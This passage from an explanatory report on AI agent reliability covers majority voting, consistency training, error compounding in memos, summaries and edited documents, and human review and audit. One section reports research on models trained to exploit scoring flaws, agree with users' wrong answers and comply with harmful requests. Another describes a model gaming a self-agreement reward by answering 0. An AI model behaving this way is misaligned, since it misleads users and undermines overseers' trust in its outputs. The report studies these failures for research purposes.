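The right answer can win with less than half of the votes when wrong answers are scattered, because it only needs to be the model's most likely answer. For example, a model that answers correctly 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time will almost always be right after enough votes.

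Voting can therefore raise average accuracy while making some failures almost certain. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 70 questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of 30 harder ones, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. With one attempt per question, it gets 62 right on average. With 11 votes per question, the average rises to between 69 and 70, but the chance of getting each hard question right falls from 20% to about 1%.

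Voting is a cleaner experiment than most because it reduces variation without adding knowledge. In Salla and colleagues' study, 20 votes raised accuracy by 2 points over a single chain of thought for each of the five models. Most errors remained after the vote, so chance differences between runs caused only a small share of them. The comparison may understate that share because the single chains used greedy decoding, which already avoids some unlucky draws.

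### A million steps without an error

Voting can help much more when a task has many steps and a single error ruins the result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes the system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi by giving each move to a separate agent call. For each move, the system samples answers until one leads the others by k votes, and it discards responses that show signs of unreliability.

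Suppose the right move has probability p and there is a single wrong alternative. The chance that the right move reaches a lead of k first is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose a model gets 99% of moves right. Without voting, it has practically no chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. With k = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about one in a million, so the whole run succeeds about 34% of the time. With k = 4, it succeeds about 99% of the time.

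Voting works only if errors are mostly random, because it can't correct a move that the model usually gets wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that errors on this puzzle are random. The paper tested models on listing the opening moves of a ten-disc version, with the discs labelled in random order so that memorised solutions were useless. The prompt supplied the procedure, and accuracy fell with the number of moves as expected if small random errors were accumulating.

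The million-step result is the strongest evidence that random errors cause failures on long tasks and that removing them prevents those failures. However, the system also divided the task into single moves, so voting alone doesn't explain the success. This division was possible because the puzzle's steps are known in advance and two proposed moves are easy to compare. By contrast, an agent handling a customer's request often has to work out the steps itself.

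Voting on each step separately can also make the steps within a run conflict more often, even as it makes the agent more consistent between runs. Suppose the booking agent from the previous section takes "one day" to mean 24 hours in 60% of runs when planning, but to mean until midnight in 60% of runs when cancelling. If the two readings are independent, the customer ends up with two tickets in 36% of runs. With 21 votes at each step, the more common reading wins 83% of the time at each, so the customer ends up with two tickets in 68% of runs.

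### Training on the model's own conclusions

*Deductive closure training* is meant to make a model's beliefs consistent during training. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama 2 7B in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. The model writes a statement and others that the statement implies or contradicts, then estimates how likely each is to be true. Software finds the most probable way to label the statements true or false without contradiction, and the researchers train the model on the result.

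For example, suppose the model gives a 60% probability to "Eleanor Roosevelt was First Lady when the war ended" and 90% to "Bess Truman was First Lady when the war ended". Labelling both true would score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, but the statements contradict each other. The best permitted choice is to reject Roosevelt and accept Truman, which scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Accepting Roosevelt and rejecting Truman scores only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The method keeps the statement the model is more confident in, so it helps only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

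On a test of factual claims, the full method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5% without outside labels. When the researchers skipped the check for contradictions but kept the other generated text, accuracy reached only 77.5%, so the check helped. But accuracy reached 80.0% when they trained the model only on statements it already considered likely, without deriving anything from them, and that was not clearly worse than the full method.

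Akyürek and colleagues also tested pairs of similar sentences of which only one was true.

| Training | Pairs with both sentences called true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 63.2% |
| Likely statements only | 20.4% | 72.2% |
| With contradictions | 12.0% | 72.0% |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 73.0% |

Adding contradictions to the training removed many of the remaining conflicts and left accuracy where it was, much like Salla and colleagues' solver.

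The method had some effect beyond the statements it started from. The researchers taught the model 1,000 new facts, such as a change of prime minister, then asked it questions that combined them with other facts, such as who the prime minister's wife is. Training on the new facts alone gave 4.1% accuracy, and training on their consequences as well gave 15.4%. This result comes closest to showing a cure for compositional failure, though some of the consequences may have stated the tested answers outright. On one test of the reversal curse, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 48.3% in the untrained direction but fell from 95.3% to 87.9% in the original direction.

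A newer method has a model compare each step of its reasoning with its other solutions to the same problem. Hu and colleagues, who found that models misstate facts they know, built the method on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces the better ones. The model scores each comparison 1 if the other solution supports the step, −1 if it contradicts the step, and 0 if it does neither. Comparisons with solutions that reached the right answer count four times as much as other comparisons. Steps with more support than others in the same solution then get more credit.

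On three small models, the method's average score across seven tests was 1.7 to 3.5 points higher than plain GRPO's and 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than the best rival method's. About two thirds of the largest gain came from one 30-problem mathematics contest, where the score rose by the equivalent of five problems. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share of answers spoiled by a misstated but known fact fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. The earlier figure is from the model before any of this training, so ordinary reinforcement learning may have produced some of the fall. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because the credit depends partly on correct answers.

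### Rewarding agreement alone

Several researchers have trained models without correct answers, rewarding a model when its answer matches the majority of its own answers to the same question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicted that this would work as long as the majority answer was more accurate than a single answer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this training can raise accuracy at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels.

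*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer to a question 45% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 55%, the training would push it towards giving the wrong answer every time. Voting would usually choose the wrong answer too, but it would leave the model unchanged, so a better method could still find the right answer among its samples.

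*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science problems with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated problems. On a problem about a sugar solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0, and it did the same on a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel. Because every sample agreed, the model received full reward. This is the kind of trivial solution that Pres and colleagues warn about. It also created a new inconsistency between the model's reasoning and its answer.

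Some methods guard against this by intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, or by requiring agreement across related questions. But the reward still comes from the model's own answers, so a mistake the model makes consistently can pass these checks.

### Making bad behavior consistent

Consistency training can also strengthen behavior unrelated to factual accuracy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven consistency methods. Some of the methods train a model on outputs chosen or revised for consistency. Another, *activation consistency training*, makes a model's internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue resemble its activity on the same prompt without the cue.

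| Behavior | Runs in which it became less common | Average change with activation consistency training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how its work is scored | 63% | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehavior after training on narrow bad examples | 72% | −17.2 |
| Relying on misleading patterns in data | 50% | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% | +18.8 |

In a control experiment, Africa and Mani trained each model on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, with no comparison or selection. This also reduced exploitation of scoring flaws by 7.1 points. The reduction appeared in 70% of runs, about as often as with the consistency methods. Much of the consistency methods' benefit may therefore come from retraining a model on its own output, whether or not that output is consistent. The control did not increase agreement with users' wrong answers, so that increase does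 seem to come from the consistency methods.

These models already agreed with users too readily, often even when the prompt contained no misleading cue. Training them to behave the same way on every prompt then spread this fault. It increased by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and by practically zero in the versions trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani induced all the faults artificially, and a few runs on 70-billion-parameter models gave a partly different pattern, so the numbers may not carry over to commercial systems.

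Compliance with harmful requests, which consistency training did not target, also rose after the training. The average score on a compliance test, scored from 0 to 1, went from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. Further training of any kind might have caused some of this increase.

Making two behaviors agree is more useful when there is good reason to trust one of them. For example, Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained models for long conversations by having them copy their own responses to complete instructions, which were the better ones.

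### Few tests on agents

Researchers have done few experiments of this kind on agents that use tools. Most of the studies above test models on questions, mathematics or short conversations. The million-step system uses agents, but on a puzzle in which nothing unexpected happens. In Mehta's small trials, described earlier, lowering the temperature had mixed effects on accuracy.

*LogicVault* comes closer to what the booking agent needed. It stores a model's earlier statements in logical form, checks each new answer against them and returns any conflict to the model for repair. With such a record, the agent could have detected the change in its interpretation of "one day" before refusing the refund. But the method was designed for contradictions between answers to related questions, and checking statements would not catch an agent that states the rule correctly and then calls the wrong tool.

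To show that consistency makes agents more reliable, an experiment would have to count completed tasks as well as contradictions. It would also need a comparison agent that uses the same number of extra model calls for ordinary rechecking. Otherwise, any improvement could come from the extra checking rather than from greater consistency.

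## What do these failures mean for systems in use?

An agent that succeeds on 99% of jobs fails about 100 times in 10,000. How much harm those failures do depends on whether anyone notices them, whether staff can reverse them, and whether they occur in cases the company already knows are risky.

### From success rates to costs

Suppose a bank's agent handles 10,000 requests a month. A failure that staff notice at once costs $10 to fix. One discovered later costs $100 if staff can reverse it and $2,000 if they can't.

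| Success rate | Noticed at once | Found later, reversible | Found later, irreversible | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 0 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 99% | 80 | 20 | 0 | $2,800 |
| 99% | 80 | 15 | 5 | $12,300 |
| 98% | 200 | 0 | 0 | $2,000 |

The agent with a 98% success rate fails twice as often as the others but costs less than two of them.

If all 100 failures come from 200 requests about joint accounts, the bank can give those requests to staff, and the agent will handle the other 9,800 without failing. If the failures are scattered, staff have to check all 10,000 jobs to find them, and checking 1,000 at random would find only about ten. Concentrated failures are easier to handle only once the bank has found the pattern, which may take many tests.

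### Reports with a few wrong claims

Even when few statements are wrong, many documents can contain an error. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, using only official filings and related company documents. Software then checked 77,272 claims from the memos against the same sources.

If each of a memo's n claims is wrong with probability p, and errors are unrelated, the memo contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The memos averaged 48 to 63 claims, which gives the expected figures below.

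| Agent | Claims contradicted by the sources | Memos with at least one | Expected if unrelated | Contradicted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 1.8% | 37% | 68% | 3.0 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 1.3% | 41% | 47% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2% | 40% | 43% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1.2% | 41% | 47% | 1.5 |

Codex made the most errors, but they affected the fewest memos because they clustered. Sometimes a cluster is one mistake repeated. For example, a Codex memo on Home Depot stated in three sections that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. Comparing the sections would not have exposed the mistake, because they agreed.

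Nothing in a memo marks the wrong claims, so a reader would have to check between 57 and 85 claims, depending on the agent, for each error found. The true error rates may be slightly lower, since human reviewers confirmed 94% of a sample of the contradictions. But the rates could be higher, because the count leaves out claims that the documents could neither confirm nor contradict.

### Summaries that change the decision

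Companies often have one model shorten a document and another act on the result. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls from large US companies. GPT-5.4 mini reduced each text to a list of points about 4% as long. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the outlook for the shares was bearish, neutral or bullish (roughly sell, hold or buy).

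The models sometimes changed their judgement when they reread the same original. The table compares how often this happened with how often their judgement changed after three kinds of summary.

| Text | Original reread | Ordinary summary | Summary told to keep context | Best-supported of two summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly filings | 7.0% | 31.5% | 21.2% | 19.5% |
| Earnings calls | 5.7% | 24.9% | 22.1% | 19.9% |

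In 10,000 filings, an ordinary summary would change about 3,150 judgements, compared with 700 on a plain rerun. A company that tested only the second model, by rerunning it on the same text, would miss most of the instability in its system.

This resembles a compositional failure, because the summaries can be accurate and the second model is fairly stable, but together they give a different result. Lost context seems to be one cause. For example, a summary might report that profits rose but omit that the company had sold a building. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back, 37% of the changed judgements returned to the original. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored only 16% to 19%.

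The last column of the table shows their remedy, in which an agent compares summaries from two models with the source and picks the better one. It cost about a third more than ordinary summaries for filings and twice as much for earnings calls. Its advantage over the simpler instruction to keep context was too small to distinguish from chance.

A changed judgement is not necessarily a worse one, because it is compared with the same model's judgement of the full text, which may itself be wrong. In a trial with a commercial forecasting product, ordinary summaries made predictions of share returns worse, but the audited summaries made them 8.3% better than the full documents did, so leaving out the right text can evidently help.

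### Documents edited many times

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures what happens when a user hands a document to a model and doesn't check the edits, across 52 fields from accounting to music notation. In one task, a model splits a charity's ledger into a file for each type of expense and then, in a separate session, merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage without an answer key.

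They ran ten such pairs in a row, making 20 edits, and scored how much of the content survived. These are the results for the three best of 19 models. The third column shows what would survive if every pair did the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | Intact after 2 edits | Expected after 20 | Intact after 20 | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 72% | 81% | 38% |
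| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 55% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 56% | 72% | 55% |

The documents were damaged less than steady compounding would predict, as one would expect if some were much easier to damage than others. Rare pairs of edits that lost at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the damage by these three models, and many runs had no such loss. Finding one document intact after a model has edited it therefore doesn't tell a user much about whether the next will be.

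The best models did damage mostly by altering content, while weaker models more often deleted it. Altered content is harder to spot than missing content. For example, a ledger with a wrong amount still has the right number of rows.

Results varied widely between fields. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models made practically no lasting errors, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving four GPT models basic tools for editing files and running code lowered their scores by 6 points on average.

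Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking the work as they go. Users also rarely ask for an edit and then its reversal. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress had been fast. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved only 15%.

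### How long agents work before a person checks

Most companies studied in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) would not have let an agent make 20 unchecked edits. The paper draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. About 68% of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In the document study, a model with tools needed about 8 to 12 tool calls for a single edit, so a ten-step limit would stop it after roughly one edit.

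Builders also limited the harm an agent could do. Some agents could only read data and suggest changes, while others worked in an isolated copy of the system until their changes passed a check. People checked the output of 74% of the agents whose builders answered a question about checking. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own, so many companies may not know their agents' success rates.

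The survey probably over-represents people in the researchers' professional networks, and it closed in October 2025. Estimates of how many companies use agents depend heavily on the definition. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) collects survey figures that range from 2% for use at scale to 57% for looser definitions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million tool calls by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and could not see checks made outside the conversation.

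If the 0.8% of tool calls that are irreversible were spread evenly, 55% of runs with 100 tool calls would include at least one. But these calls are probably concentrated in certain agents, such as those that email customers, and a company can supervise those agents more closely.

People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where an agent has more opportunities to fail. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without any approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may have been watching its work rather than approving each step.

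### Checking the result and shortening the task

The most direct safeguard is to check the final state. This would have caught the bank's agent that told Daniel Wright it had updated his access, and many of the ThinkingBox failures that looked like successes. Real work has no correct database to compare against, so a company has to write rules, such as "a customer who switches flights ends up with one ticket". Writing rules for each kind of task takes effort, and a plausible but wrong value may not break any of them.

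A final check also misses forbidden steps and poor workmanship. *DEMM-Bench* cites a study in which software maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. The share they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed automated tests.

Dividing a task into shorter parts gives damage less chance to build up, provided someone checks each part before the next begins. But it also creates handovers, and the investment study shows how much a summary can lose in one. Passing on the original document with the summary would let the next agent recover a missing caveat, though it would have more text to read.

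### Human review

Agents with the same success rate can need very different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, which helped determine the cases sent to a clinician.

On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet's. In 10,000 cases, that is 960 more reviews for GPT-5.4, even though it was slightly more accurate on its own. Sonnet's confidence presumably predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did, though chance may explain some of the difference.

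If reviewers are right 90% of the time, having them review a random fifth of the cases would bring either agent to 76% accuracy on average. The actual review requirements are higher, perhaps because the method needs statistical evidence from new cases that the system meets the target. At 76% accuracy, a system still gets 2,400 of 10,000 cases wrong. Even if these reviewers checked every case, 1,000 errors would remain.

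A company can save review time by letting the agent take some kinds of action without approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats advice to do this once people approve about 95% of the agent's proposals unchanged, but to always require human approval for irreversible actions. That exception follows from the costs above. The 95% threshold comes from one practitioner's article, and no measurements support it. Proposals containing mistakes that reviewers routinely overlook would also count towards the 95%.

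### Reruns and abstaining

Running a job more than once catches random errors but misses consistent ones. Suppose that 40 of the 100 failures in 10,000 jobs are mistakes the agent makes every time, and the other 60 are random. The company runs every job twice and sends it to staff if the results differ. The results will differ for about 120 jobs, since each run has its own 60 random failures. If staff settle these correctly, the success rate rises to about 99.6%.

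All 40 consistent failures go undetected, and more reruns won't reveal them. The company has also doubled its computing bill. It has to do the runs on copies of its database so that the agent doesn't issue the same refund twice. Unlike majority voting, which always picks an answer, abstaining sends the disputed cases to someone else.

Tan and colleagues found that other ways of detecting errors, including asking a model whether its answer is true, also work less well on consistent mistakes. Probes of a model's internal activity worked best. On science questions, such a probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.79 on consistent mistakes, and adding a probe of a second model raised this to 0.87. The method requires training examples of right and wrong answers, and access to the models' internals, which most companies don't have for commercial models.

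Comparing the answers of different models is simpler, but their errors may not be independent. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on whether to buy or sell 24 large US-listed stocks. In more than 95% of the cases where all three models gave advice on the same stock, all three outputs were to buy. Abstaining whenever the models disagreed would have blocked fewer than 5% of these cases.

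The correlation between the models' errors, ρ, was 0.96. The number of independent voters that three models are worth is

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

which here is 1.03, so the second and third models added almost nothing. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the errors had been independent.

This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that different models seldom repeat the same consistent mistake. But their questions had many possible wrong answers, while a choice between buying and selling has only one wrong answer. When the market falls, many buy recommendations also turn out wrong at once. Zhang's data come from a single market over nine months, so the correlation may be lower elsewhere. A second model is probably a better check on facts than on forecasts.

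### Testing and audit

One successful run is weak evidence that a system works. If an agent succeeds in n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate f that is still plausible at the 95% level is given by

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

After one success, the agent's failure rate f could be as high as 95%. After ten successes in a row, it could be as high as 26%. It takes 299 successes in a row to show that the agent fails less than 1% of the time.

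Those runs should mostly be on different tasks. If results on the same task have a correlation of ρ, the formula for correlated voters implies that k runs of that task estimate average success only as precisely as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) runs on separate tasks. With ρ = 0.8, running 100 tasks ten times each is about as precise as running 122 tasks once each. However, only repeated runs can show which tasks have unstable results.

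Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used repeated runs in this way to test a classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions. If the classifier allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, the developers usually found that the policy or prompt was unclear. They then clarified it, which dealt with the cause of the inconsistency that a majority vote would have left in place.

Testing only one phrasing of a question has a similar weakness, because the models that Kelly and colleagues tested treated four versions of an easy question almost as separate questions. An auditor checking whether an agent applies a refund rule correctly should therefore vary the customer's wording, the amounts and the order of the details. For some cases, the auditor also needs an answer worked out independently, because an agent that misreads the rule the same way every time will not contradict itself.

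Tests also need to be as long as the real work. After two edits in the document study, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had each preserved about 91% of the content. After 20, GPT-5 had preserved 48% and Kimi 64%, so a short test would not have shown this difference.

Inconsistency makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. If an agent fails a job in 20% of runs, a single rerun after the repair will succeed 80% of the time even if the repair did nothing. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation only after 14 successes in a row (0.8^14 is about 4%). Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the original failure, so they need the full trajectory of the failed run, including who approved each action. *DEMM-Bench* warns that an audit can look complete even when one missing approval record leaves it unclear whether an action was authorized.

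Test results can also go out of date. Some teams Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents' workflows. A company that changes its model therefore has to test the whole system again, even if the new model scores higher on public benchmarks.
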